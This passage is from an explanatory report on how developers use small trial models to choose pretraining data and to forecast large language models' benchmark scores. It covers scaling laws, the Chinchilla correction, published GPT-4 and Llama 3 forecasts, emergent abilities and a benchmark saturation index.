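Next, they averaged a model's scores over its last few checkpoints instead of using only the final one. With 60-million-parameter trial models and a ranking based on 30 benchmarks combined, this raised decision accuracy from 68.9% to 71.3%, a small gain that requires no extra training. The remaining method was to stop counting right answers altogether, which helped far more on hard tests.

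### The floor effect

Small models score near chance on tests hard enough to separate the best models. This floor effect is the main reason a team can't simply run its trial models on the benchmarks it hopes to do well on. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on the previous generation of Olmo, describes a billion-parameter model that, after its main stage of pretraining, scored about 25% on MMLU and ARC Challenge, which mostly offer four options, and 10% on MMLU Pro, which offers up to ten. Two models that are both guessing will still get different scores, typically a point or two apart on a thousand questions, so a team that used those scores to choose its data would be choosing at random.

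Part of the problem is the multiple-choice format, because small models struggle to connect an answer with its letter. Magnusson and colleagues avoided letters and compared the probabilities a model gave to the text of each answer. In that format, even small models did better than guessing on nine of the ten benchmarks, and MMLU became one of the benchmarks that took the least compute to predict.

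The format doesn't help if the model rarely ranks the right answer first. But a better model can give the right answer a higher probability even when it still picks a wrong one. Using the average probability of the correct answer, Magnusson and colleagues correctly predicted more than 80% of pairs on MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and two coding benchmarks with only 0.01% of the target compute. On the coding benchmarks, small-scale accuracy had been almost useless for prediction.

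The advantage of probability measures over accuracy tends to shrink as the trial models grow. At small scale, the total probability of all the answer options, including the wrong ones, predicted the ranking of recipes about as well as the probability of the right answer alone. This suggests that small models' probabilities mostly reflect whether a recipe contains text on the subject. Larger models also have to tell right answers from plausible wrong ones. Consistent with this, once the trial models came within a factor of ten of the target compute, accuracy tended to become the better predictor, and some probability measures became less reliable than they had been at smaller scale.

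Heineman and colleagues similarly replaced each benchmark's usual score with bits per byte on the correct answer, the loss measure worked through earlier for the MMLU question. The table shows the percentage of recipe pairs whose order was the same with 150-million-parameter models as with billion-parameter models.

| Benchmark | Usual score | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 74.3 | 95.3 |
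| SocialIQA (social situations) | 55.0 | 80.0 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 73.3 | 72.7 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 46.0 | 76.7 |
| Minerva MATH (competition mathematics) | 51.0 | 90.0 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 68.3 | 95.3 |
| Average of all 30 benchmarks | 77.0 | 83.7 |

The formula that Heineman and colleagues give for decision accuracy applies the same measure to the small and the large models. The 90% for Minerva MATH therefore seems to mean that small models predict which recipe will give the large model a lower loss on the correct solutions, not which will help it solve more problems. Magnusson and colleagues tested the two targets separately. When the target was accuracy, no measure on the small models predicted the mathematics rankings much better than chance. When they used answer probability for both the small models and the target, decision accuracy passed 80%. They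 leave open whether changing the target is justified. It is if a lower loss on solutions at one billion parameters leads to more solved problems at 30 billion, which their models are too small to test.

Ettinger and colleagues also used bits per byte in their trial runs for Olmo 3, and kept ordinary scores for large models. To decide which tests suit which size, they examined open models trained with between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵ operations and looked for the scales at which each benchmark starts and stops being informative. They also used 23,000 scores from 70 outside models to group benchmarks that rank models alike, so that a decision about code data is based on a group of coding tests rather than one noisy benchmark.

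### Fitted curves against simple ranking

Ranking at one size has an obvious blind spot. If recipe A is ahead at 150 million parameters but B improves faster, B may win at a billion, and no test at the smaller size alone will show it. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) makes this objection, pointing out that an advantage at one scale may persist, grow or reverse at another. The alternative is to train several sizes on each recipe, fit a curve to the scores and extend it to the target size. (How such curves get from loss to scores is a matter for the next section.)

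Magnusson and colleagues tried eight versions of this method. For the same compute, none made better decisions than ranking the recipes at a single size. One reason is that fitting a curve requires training models of at least three sizes, while a team that trains only the largest can use the compute it saves to make that model larger. Another is that the predictions contain errors. The five best versions missed the target model's accuracy by about three points on average, and the worst missed by 65. Some of that error is probably common to all recipes and cancels when a team compares them, but the rest can easily reverse the ranking of two recipes that perform similarly.

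Crossovers may also matter less than the objection implies, since ranking at one size could not have reached 80% if the recipes had constantly changed places. Magnusson and colleagues saw the recipes' curves cross frequently, but found it hard to tell real crossings from noise.

A formula can also fit well and still be no help in choosing data. *Meta Models* (2026) reports that model size explains 97.6% of the variation in loss across the DataDecide models, so a formula that used size and ignored data would fit very well. Among models of the same size, the data recipe explains 99.2% of the variation.

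Later work has tried to make the curves more robust and to use them for more than ranking datasets. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) uses a method from educational testing that accounts for each question's difficulty, and reports more robust curves on the same 25 recipes, especially for poor benchmarks. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* estimates compute multipliers from curves based on 53 models per dataset, the largest trained with about eight times the compute of a DataDecide target run. A multiplier of two means that one dataset needs half the compute of another to reach the same performance. A team needs this estimate, which a ranking can't provide, when the better data is also more expensive to produce.

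### The same settings for every recipe

In DataDecide, the training settings depended on the size of the model but not on the data recipe. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* that this can mislead, although it looks like good experimental practice. A recipe may lose a trial only because the shared settings suited another recipe better. In a company, one team typically picks the data and another then adjusts the training settings to suit it, so the company needs to know how good each recipe can become with its own best settings.

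They found that the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters, mattered most. They trained 125-million-parameter models on DCLM, a filtered web collection, and on a version of it with stricter removal of duplicates. DCLM gave better loss and benchmark results at one common learning rate, but the stricter version did better on both at a slightly higher rate that is also within the range practitioners use.

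A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. After one training step with learning rate η, the loss on the test text changes by approximately

−η (g_test · g_train) + (η²/2) (g_trainᵀ H g_train)

Here g_train and g_test are the gradients, the directions in which the loss on each text rises fastest, and H describes how sharply the test loss curves. The first term is the benefit of learning from text that resembles the test. The second is the penalty for overshooting, which grows with the square of the learning rate η. Suppose, with invented numbers, that recipe A reduces the loss by 10η − 5,000η² and recipe B by 8η − 1,000η². At a learning rate of 0.0001, A reduces the loss by 0.00095 and B by 0.00079, so A is better. At 0.001, A reduces it by 0.005 and B by 0.007, so B is better even though neither dataset has changed.

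The remedy is to train the small models with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual, so that the first term dominates. Wang and colleagues tested this on 23 recipes, tuning the settings of the larger models separately for each one. They measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. With standard learning rates, the correlation between small and large models was below 0.75. With low ones, it was above 0.92 for all three small models they tried. A team that used the standard rate and took only its few top-ranked recipes forward could end up with a loss more than 0.25 higher than the best recipe would have given.

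One drawback of the low learning rate is that the model learns very little, so its loss mainly reflects how closely the training text resembles the test text, as Wang and colleagues explain. Their main test was loss on the Pile, a large mixed collection of text, and ten of their 23 recipes were mixtures drawn from the Pile, so resemblance was bound to matter a lot. But the improvement also appeared on most of their other measures, including ordinary benchmarks, so resemblance is unlikely to explain all of it.

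The criticism applies directly to DataDecide, which Wang and colleagues mention by name. Its 80% figure measures how well small models predict large ones when neither has settings tuned to the data. Wang and colleagues trained their own target models and did not retune DataDecide's, so nobody knows how many of the 300 pairs would switch order after tuning.

### Scoring a small model on an expert's solution

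The floor effect is worst for reasoning, which teams increasingly want their data to improve. In *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025) tested models of several sizes on 500 competition mathematics problems throughout their training on one dataset. The larger models improved steadily, but the billion-parameter model's scores were erratic and drifted downwards, so anyone relying on them would have concluded that more training made the model worse. Developers therefore often use trial models of up to 15 billion parameters for reasoning, and a single training run for a 7-billion-parameter model can cost over $50,000.

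The rBridge method tests a small model on a step-by-step solution written by a leading model, so the small model doesn't have to solve the problem itself. It measures how improbable each token of the solution is under the small model, and gives more weight to tokens to which the leading model assigned high probability. This emphasizes the steps that matter, such as an intermediate sum, over phrasing and layout. Written-out reasoning also suits small models better than a benchmark's own answer key because it is more like the continuous text they were trained on. On five benchmarks, small models' average loss was about 75% lower on the written-out reasoning than on the answer keys.

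On DataDecide's 25 recipes, with trial models of under 100 million parameters, rBridge reached a decision accuracy of 80.8% and matched the results of earlier measures with 100 to 733 times less compute. However, this comparison used only ARC Challenge and CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. Koh and colleagues left out the harder benchmarks because the target models were too small to give stable scores on them.

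Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, also have the small model read expert solutions, but they compute many statistics instead of one, such as how often the expert's next token is among the model's top five guesses, or how uncertain the model is. Combining ten statistics with eight ways of weighting the tokens gives 80 candidate measures. Since the method needs only the expert's text, the expert can be a person or a commercial model that doesn't reveal its probabilities. The best measure ranked more than 85% of the DataDecide pairs correctly with about a hundred-thousandth of the target compute. Trial models scored on ordinary accuracy needed about 10,000 times more compute to do as well.

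That figure makes the method look better than it is, because Patel and colleagues chose the best of the 80 measures after seeing the results. A team with no target models to check against would have to guess which measure to use, and none was best in every setting studied. Patel and colleagues also compared 18 finished reasoning models from different families. On these, rBridge's scores had a rank correlation of only 0.33 with actual performance, while a combination of their own measures reached 0.81 on benchmarks not used to fit it. So a measure that works well for choosing between datasets may work poorly for choosing between models.

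Both methods rest on the plausible idea that a model too weak to solve a problem can still predict the solution more or less well, depending on its training data. But on DataDecide, both only had to predict how data recipes would rank by the large model's results on multiple-choice questions that demand little reasoning. Patel and colleagues know of no comparable collection of models for testing whether small runs can be used to choose data for hard reasoning.

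### Far below the frontier

A target run in DataDecide took about 7 × 10²⁰ operations. Training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took about 1,400 times as many, and the largest open models that its developers examined took more than 10,000 times as many. The learning-rate experiments also stop at one billion parameters. Koh and colleagues went up to 32 billion when they varied how long a model trained on a single data mixture, but their comparison of two mixtures had a target of 7 billion parameters.

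Measuring decision accuracy at larger sizes would be expensive because it requires training even the losing recipes at full size, which small experiments are meant to avoid. Magnusson and colleagues could do this for 25 recipes at one billion parameters, whereas a leading developer would have to pay for several of its largest runs and expect to discard most of the models. Large companies may have learned something from their own medium-sized runs, but they have not published a comparable test.

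We can't assume the 80% figure holds at those sizes. A larger jump from trial to target makes it more likely that the ranking of recipes will change. But larger developers can train larger trial models, which would score above chance on some benchmarks where smaller ones don't. The benchmarks would also have to change, because the ten in DataDecide were chosen to suit small models, and small models give the least guidance on the mathematics and coding tests that matter more for large ones.

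## Forecasting a large model's performance before paying for it

After choosing a data recipe, a developer still has to decide how large a training run to pay for. They need to know how much better the model would be with ten times the compute and whether the improvement would be worth the price, which a ranking of recipes doesn't show.

As Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic argued in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), developers can predict part of a large model's performance quite precisely before training it. Loss falls so regularly as parameters, text and compute increase that developers can work out in advance what a given loss will cost. A lower loss also tends to go with better results across many tasks. The researchers concluded that scaling laws "de-risk investments in large models" and make building them more like engineering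 than trial and error.

They thought specific abilities were much harder to predict. A developer could be fairly sure that a larger model would be better on average without knowing whether it could add three-digit numbers or write a working program. One task is a tiny part of everything a model can produce, so they compared predicting it to forecasting the weather on a particular day, which is harder than forecasting a seasonal average. The same uncertainty applies to harmful abilities. In their view, predictable average gains encourage companies to build larger models, even though unpredictable abilities make the consequences of releasing them difficult to foresee.

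This may suit an investor, who can profit from a general improvement regardless of which tasks improve, but it's much less useful to a safety team that has to plan for one dangerous ability.

### From compute to loss, and from loss to a score

To forecast a benchmark score, developers usually take two steps. They first train several small models and fit a curve that relates training compute C to loss:

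L(C) = A/C^α + E

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, since even a perfect model can't know which name a novelist will give the next character. The rest of the loss shrinks as compute grows, at a rate set by α. The second step converts loss into accuracy with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

accuracy(L) = b + a/(1 + e^(−k(L − L₀)))

Here b is the score from guessing, a + b is the highest possible score, and L₀ is the loss at the midpoint of the rise. The steepness k is negative because accuracy goes up as loss goes down.

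Suppose a team trains three models and tests them on four-option questions, measuring loss in bits per byte on the correct answers. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 1.000 | 29% |
| 10²¹ | 0.854 | 38% |
| 10²² | 0.751 | 53% |
| 10²⁴ (forecast) | 0.626 | 76% |

The first tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.146 and the second by 0.103, about 71% as much. Under the formula, with E = 0.5 and α = 0.15, each further tenfold increase lowers the loss by 71% as much as the one before. The next two drops are therefore 0.073 and 0.052, which gives a predicted loss of 0.626 at 10²⁴ operations. A sigmoid with b = 0.25, a = 0.75, L₀ = 0.7 and k = −10 matches the three measured accuracies and gives a score of 76% at the predicted loss.

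Small errors in the first step can grow in the second. If the loss forecast were 5% too high, the predicted score would be about five points lower. The choice of formula also affects the forecast. A team that left out E and fitted a simple power law to its two largest runs would predict a loss of 0.580 and a score of 83%. The team could easily accept that curve, because it misses the smallest run by only about 3%.

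### The wrong split between size and data

The best-known scaling law left out E, the level that loss approaches as compute grows. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found that loss was proportional to 1/C^0.050, where C is training compute, so ten times the compute reduced loss by about 11%. They recognised that the curve would have to flatten eventually, but saw no sign of this in their data.

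Kaplan and colleagues also advised developers on how to divide a compute budget between a larger model and more training text. Training compute, C, is roughly 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, so at a fixed budget, increasing one means reducing the other. They estimated that the best N grows as C^0.73 and the best D as C^0.27. By this estimate, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.5 times larger and use about 1.8 times as much text.

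Developers largely did this between 2020 and 2022, going from GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, to Gopher, with 280 billion, and Megatron-Turing NLG, with 530 billion. All three were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, checked the advice by training more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. One of their methods was to fit a formula with separate terms for size and data:

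L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The second term is the loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the loss from having too little text. Minimising the sum with C = 6ND held fixed gives a best N that grows as C^(β/(α+β)). Their three methods gave values between 0.46 and 0.50 for this exponent, so a developer should increase parameters and text in roughly equal proportion.

The two rules give similar model sizes when the increase in compute is small. With ten times the compute, an exponent of 0.73 gives a model 5.4 times as large, while an exponent of 0.5 gives one 3.2 times as large. With a thousand times the compute, the factors are 155 and 32, so the first rule gives a model almost five times as large as the second. Developers who used small runs to plan very large ones were therefore the most exposed to the error.

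Hoffmann and colleagues tested their rule against Gopher. With the same amount of compute, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, compared with Gopher's 60.0%, and did better in 51 of the 57 subjects and worse in four. On BIG-bench, a varied collection of tasks, it averaged 65.1%, compared with Gopher's 54.4%. It also cost less to run because it was a quarter of Gopher's size. A panel of competitive forecasters had expected the best MMLU score to reach 63.4% by June 2023, more than a year after Chinchilla's result.

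The different split may not account for the whole gap, because Chinchilla also used a better optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) and divided text into tokens slightly differently. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) instead compares the two fitted laws. It estimates that, to reach the same loss, the older rule needs 1.75 times as much compute as the newer one at the scale of GPT-2, and four times as much at the scale of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters.

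Researchers disagree about what went wrong in the original experiments. Hoffmann and colleagues blamed a learning-rate schedule that Kaplan and colleagues had kept the same for every run, which made short runs look worse than necessary. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced Kaplan's law and found that this explanation was not essential. They could account for the difference by counting the compute used by the model's last layer, changing the length of the warm-up at the start of training, and tuning the optimiser separately for each model size. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute much of the difference to leaving out the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into numbers, when counting a model's size. Both of these later explanations involve parts of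 the network that make up a much larger share of small models than of large ones.

Benchmark scores had given developers little reason to suspect a mistake, because larger models kept scoring higher than smaller ones. The scores were accurate, but nobody had trained a smaller model on much more text for comparison. As with rejected data recipes, somebody had to train the alternative at full cost to find out whether it was better.

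The newer rule, often summarised as 20 tokens per parameter, is not universal either. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that it minimises only the training loss for a given training budget. A company that expects many users may prefer to train a smaller model for far longer, because it will be cheaper to run. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that when Meta fitted its own law for Llama 3, the best split for its largest budget was 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, or about 41 tokens per parameter. Meta also found that at large budgets the loss changes little near the optimum, so a small error in the split does little harm, but Gopher, at four times the size of a better model, was too far from the optimum for this to apply.

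### What OpenAI and Meta predicted

According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss shortly after training began, without using any partial results from the run. It fitted the formula with E to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, which was not in the training data, and the prediction proved highly accurate. The company could not afford to try many settings at this size, and a run that matched the forecast gave it more confidence that training had gone well.

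Predicting what the model could do was harder. OpenAI used HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems, and models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It found that the average logarithm of the pass rate followed an approximate power law:

−average[log(pass rate)] = α/C^k

On this scale, an improvement from 1% to 10% counts as much as one from 10% to 100%. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group, which is the one plotted in the report. It was almost as good for the other groups, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one.

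OpenAI registered its predictions in advance, so it could not choose a formula after seeing the result. But the method requires every small model to solve a problem at least occasionally, so it can't predict when a model will first solve a problem that all smaller ones fail. This was most likely to happen on the 15 excluded problems. OpenAI also kept GPT-4's size and training compute secret, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation.

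The same report describes a task on which a forecast would probably have failed. The task, Hindsight Neglect, came from a contest to find tasks that larger models do worse on. Accuracy had fallen as OpenAI's earlier models grew, and extending that curve would have predicted a further decline, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

Meta used the two-step method to forecast how its largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, would score on ARC Challenge, the harder set of ARC's science questions. It fitted the trend from compute to loss on trial models trained with up to 10²² operations, then extended it to the 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations of the final run, 3,800 times as many. It fitted the sigmoid from loss to accuracy on both the trial models and its older Llama 2 models. The largest Llama 2 model had used about a fiftieth of the final run's compute, so the second step required a much shorter extrapolation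 than the first.

Meta described the forecast as quite accurate and only slightly too low. This is a success for the loss curve, but weaker evidence that developers can predict abilities, because it covers a single benchmark on which GPT-4 had already scored 96.3%. Meta expected a model of roughly that quality, so someone who guessed a score in the nineties would probably have done well too.

### Sixteen small models for 1% of the compute

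Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, tested the two-step method on more benchmarks and reported the inaccurate predictions. They trained 16 models, at four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with each size trained on four amounts of text. Training this "ladder" took less than 1% of the compute used for the two models whose scores they wanted to predict, which had 7 and 13 billion parameters. The 13-billion-parameter model took about 200 times as much compute as the largest model on the ladder.

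First, they used Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, which has separate terms for model size and data, but fitted it to the loss on each benchmark's correct answers. They then converted that loss to accuracy with a sigmoid. The table compares their predictions with the results, in percentage points. The last two columns show the differences between the 13-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter models.

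| Benchmark | 13B forecast | 13B actual | Forecast gain over 7B | Actual gain over 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 51.3 | 51.6 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| HellaSwag | 85.3 | 83.2 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| PIQA | 82.1 | 83.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| SocialIQA | 59.9 | 61.6 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 77.6 | 74.1 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.9 | 48.6 | 0.7 | −0.8 |
| ARC Easy | 77.2 | 87.2 | 0.6 | 2.6 |
| ARC Challenge | 52.7 | 63.8 | 1.2 | 1.9 |

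For the first four benchmarks, the forecasts were within about two points for both models. The forecasts for the two ARC tests were off by 8 to 11 points, because the predicted loss was too high and the sigmoid gave too low an accuracy for that loss, so the two errors added up. Bhagia and colleagues also found that ARC scores varied more between neighbouring checkpoints, which makes them harder to predict.

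A forecast that is off by 11 points need not mislead a manager deciding whether to pay for the 13-billion-parameter model, which took about 2.4 times as much compute as the smaller one. The manager needs to know the expected gain over the smaller model. Most of the forecast gains, including the one on ARC Challenge, were within a point of the actual gains, because the errors were similar for both models and largely cancelled out. Chance could easily explain the drop on OpenBookQA, which was tested with 500 questions. But the cancellation depends on the two models being fairly close in scale, so it may not hold when a company is considering a model a hundred times larger than its last.

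These results also come from a selected set of tests. Bhagia and colleagues dropped two of the ten benchmarks in their suite, BoolQ and WinoGrande, because the ladder models' scores on them did not rise steadily with scale.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Ganguli and colleagues gave three examples of abilities that a smooth curve would not have predicted. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of three-digit additions right. The 13-billion version got 8%, and the 175-billion version got 80%. Gopher models below 6 billion parameters scored under 30% on MMLU, barely better than guessing, while the full model scored 60%. Google's code-writing model improved very little over a hundredfold increase in size, but when it then doubled from 68 to 138 billion parameters, the share of its programs that solved a given problem rose from 6% to 13%.

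One reply is that the scoring method creates the jump. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) summarises earlier work, some of it by members of the same team, which found that abrupt gains can result from the choice of metric or from testing too few samples.

Addition shows how this could happen. Suppose a sum has a three-digit answer and the model gets each digit right independently with probability p, so it gets the whole answer right with probability p³. If p rises from 20% to 43% to 93%, the share of correct sums rises from 0.8% to 8% to 80%, much like GPT-3's results. A tester who counted correct digits would have seen substantial progress long before the model could reliably add. Small samples can also hide early progress. A model that solves one problem in a thousand has about a 60%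 chance of scoring zero on a test of 500 problems.

If this explanation is right, developers can forecast some apparently sudden abilities by measuring partial success. The jump still matters, because someone who needs a correct sum has no use for two correct digits out of three. Similarly, a model might improve steadily at each step of a long, dangerous task but become useful to an attacker quite suddenly.

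*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reviews the later research and concludes that a careful choice of metric reduces irregular scaling without eliminating it. Schaeffer and colleagues cite a claim by Du and others that abilities become predictable only after the loss falls below a certain threshold. If so, a team whose trial models all have losses above the threshold can't extrapolate from them, however finely it scores their answers.

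In their own experiments, Schaeffer and colleagues found a different problem, which affects even ordinary multiple-choice tests. They measured how closely the score on each question followed training compute, using five families of models and 12 benchmarks. On ARC Challenge, the log probability of the correct answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. That share fell to about 40% when they divided the correct answer's probability by the total probability of all the answer options. Marking each answer right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

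Accuracy on multiple-choice questions is hard to predict because it depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers as well as the correct one. Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 2% and the most tempting wrong one 1%, so it chooses correctly. A larger model gives them 6% and 8%. It has tripled the probability of the correct answer but now gets the question wrong. A scaling law for the correct answer alone can't predict this, because it doesn't describe how the probabilities of the wrong answers change. The Brier score, which gives partial credit based on the probabilities of all the options, did not help much, since it also depends on the wrong answers.

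This probably explains part of the trouble with two-step forecasts, which usually start from the loss on the correct answer and use the sigmoid to account for everything else. That works if the wrong answers behave the same way for small and large models. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the probabilities of wrong answers separately.

### One simple law and 28 irregular tasks

Researchers at Apple think developers can skip the loss altogether. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, relate accuracy Q directly to compute:

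−log(Q) = A/C^α

For multiple-choice tests, they first rescale Q so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1. Suppose a model scores 10% on this scale and another trained with ten times the compute scores 20%. The law predicts 32% after another tenfold increase and 46% after one more. The gains grow at first and shrink later, so the law produces an S-shaped curve with only two fitted numbers and no sigmoid.

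Krajewski and colleagues at Apple trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on 12 benchmarks, including some for mathematics and programming. They fitted their law to smaller runs and used it to predict larger ones. In one comparison, the average relative error was 4.7%, and the largest miss was 5.6 points, on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. In another, the average relative error was 2.0%, while two-step methods missed by more than 6%, although they had often fitted the small models better. The team attributes the larger misses to errors in the first step growing in the second.

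Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. They re-examined 46 tasks that Gadre and others had tested in 2024. On 18 of them (39%), performance followed a simple curve as loss fell. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to fit a curve, or showed no trend.

They also found that the result could depend on seemingly minor choices. To compare models trained on different data, researchers measure their loss on a common text. When this text was C4, a collection of web pages, models trained on the RedPajama dataset seemed to improve faster on CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, than models trained on C4, but the order reversed when the text was computer code. Trends on similar tests also differed between two studies. CommonsenseQA scores rose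 and fell in Gadre's experiments but followed a clean curve in DataDecide, the collection of models trained on 25 data recipes. BoolQ showed no trend in DataDecide, apparently because its models covered too narrow a range of loss.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Apple's team chose 12 popular benchmarks, kept the data mixture and training method fixed, and ignored runs that scored less than five points above guessing. It also predicted models with at most 6.7 times the compute of the largest run used for fitting. Meta's forecast covered a factor of 3,800, which is much harder, and Apple's results don't show that the direct law would beat the two-step method over so large a gap. Lourie and colleagues used results from only two projects and say that better methods may yet make forecasts reliable.

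The fixed data mixture is probably the most important difference. *Small-Scale Experiments* describes work by Mayilvahanan and others in which loss corresponded closely to ability as long as the training data stayed the same, even when the researchers changed the model's design. A developer therefore has good reason to use these curves when scaling up an existing model, but much less reason if the training data also changes.

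Either way, a developer can cheaply test a curve before relying on it by fitting it to all but the largest trial model and checking whether it predicts that model's performance. Lourie and colleagues recommend checking for a trend in each new setting instead of assuming one. Krajewski and colleagues found that forecasts became reliable only once the trial models passed a certain amount of compute, which differed between tasks. Testing the curve this way would have exposed many of the 28 irregular tasks, but it can't detect a jump that occurs only in models larger than the trial models.

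### Later training and repeated attempts

All these forecasts predict a model's performance from its pretraining. In 2023, such forecasts covered most of what developers wanted to know. OpenAI found that GPT-4's exam results came mainly from pretraining, and that later training on human feedback did not change its average multiple-choice score.

This is less true of models that learn to reason at length. Three more weeks of post-training raised Olmo 3's score on a mathematics competition by almost six points. No curve based on pretraining compute could have predicted this gain, because the amount of pretraining did not change. Krajewski and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say that later training stages may require different formulas.

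The benefit of training late on selected material can also depend on the model's size. When Meta added practice problems from two mathematics benchmarks near the end of pretraining, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 improved by 24.0% on GSM8K and 6.4% on MATH, the harder of the two, but the 405-billion-parameter model hardly improved. A team that had tested this only on the small model would have greatly overestimated the benefit for the large one.

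Developers can also spend more compute when the model is answering. The Apple team studied the simplest way of doing this, which is to let a model write k separate programs for a problem and count the problem as solved if any of them works. It extended its law to include both training compute and the number of attempts:

log(−log Q) = log A + α log C + β log k + δ (log C)(log k)

The last term lets the benefit of extra attempts vary between models. On HumanEval, larger training budgets increased the benefit of each additional attempt. The researchers fitted the formula to results from smaller models with up to 32 attempts, then predicted the remaining results with an average error of 2.8 points.

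A developer could use such a law to compare the cost of a larger model with the cost of running a smaller one many times. But a high score is useful only if somebody can tell which of the k programs works. Tests can identify working code, whereas a user asking for legal advice would have to pick the right answer from many. A model can also notice and correct its own mistakes in one long chain of reasoning, which it can't do across separate attempts, so a developer can't use the formula to predict how much a score would improve with longer reasoning.

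## When the best models can no longer be told apart

The forecasts in the previous section assume that a better model gets a visibly better score, which stops being true when the leading models' scores bunch together. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, five models from five developers scored between 98.2% and 99.2% in 2025. The best model answered five more questions correctly than the fifth-best, and a model far better at mathematics could have beaten the top score by only four questions.

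Models can also have nearly equal scores well below 100%. On LiveBench, whose makers regularly replace its questions to keep them out of training data, the top five models scored about 79%, within 1.1 points of one another. And a test can still separate models that all outperform people. For these reasons, *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines saturation by the gap between models instead of by a high score or a comparison with humans.

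Akhtar and colleagues' definition requires the best models to be statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score the test allows in practice. They call a test stagnated if the best models are indistinguishable but still have room to improve. A new kind of model can end stagnation. Akhtar and Reuel give the first ARC-AGI puzzle test as an example in slides about the study.

### Sixty benchmarks and one index

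Ott and others examined thousands of benchmarks in 2022 and found that saturation was common. Akhtar and colleagues point out that Ott's group did not define saturation numerically or study its causes.

To find tests that matter to developers, Akhtar and colleagues read 61 model reports published between January 2022 and November 2025 by companies including OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The reports used 190 benchmarks. From these, the researchers chose tests that appeared in at least five reports, then added some widely cited tests and some of underrepresented types, such as multilingual ones. All 60 tests they selected were text-only and had a clear scoring procedure and usable leaderboards.

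For each benchmark they took the best score, s₁, and the fifth-best, s₅, both as fractions. With n questions in the test, they calculated

SE = √(s₁(1 − s₁)/√n + s₅(1 − s₅)/√n)

R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE

saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is 1 when the top five models tie and approaches 0 as their scores spread out. Akhtar and colleagues classify saturation as high at 0.7 or above and very high at 0.9 or above.

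The formula for SE divides by √n, where the ordinary standard error divides by n, so it treats a test of 500 questions as if it had about 22. The researchers did not want the largest benchmarks to look unsaturated merely because of their size, which ranges from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand across the benchmarks.

Suppose the best model scores 92.5% and the fifth-best 91.5%. The table shows the index for tests of 500 and 5,000 questions, with the ordinary standard error for comparison.

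| Questions | SE in the study | R | Saturation index | Index with the ordinary standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 8.1 points | 0.12 | 0.98 | 0.71 |
| 5,000 | 4.6 points | 0.22 | 0.95 | 0.03 |

Both tests are very highly saturated by the study's definition, and a test would need about 275,000 questions for a one-point gap to bring the index below 0.7. Yet the gap on the larger test is 1.8 standard errors, which is close to significant by ordinary statistics. Comparing the models question by question, as Miller recommends, could easily make it significant. A high index therefore doesn't prove that a test can't separate the leading models.

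The ordinary formula would err in the opposite direction. If five models were equally good, luck alone would typically spread their scores over about 1.6 standard errors, which gives an index of 0.07, or low saturation. The index works better for ranking benchmarks than for deciding whether any one of them is saturated. A check in the version of the paper that Akhtar and colleagues presented at ICML, a machine learning conference, supports this. When they switched to the ordinary formula, the order of the benchmarks stayed much the same, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five saturation bands.

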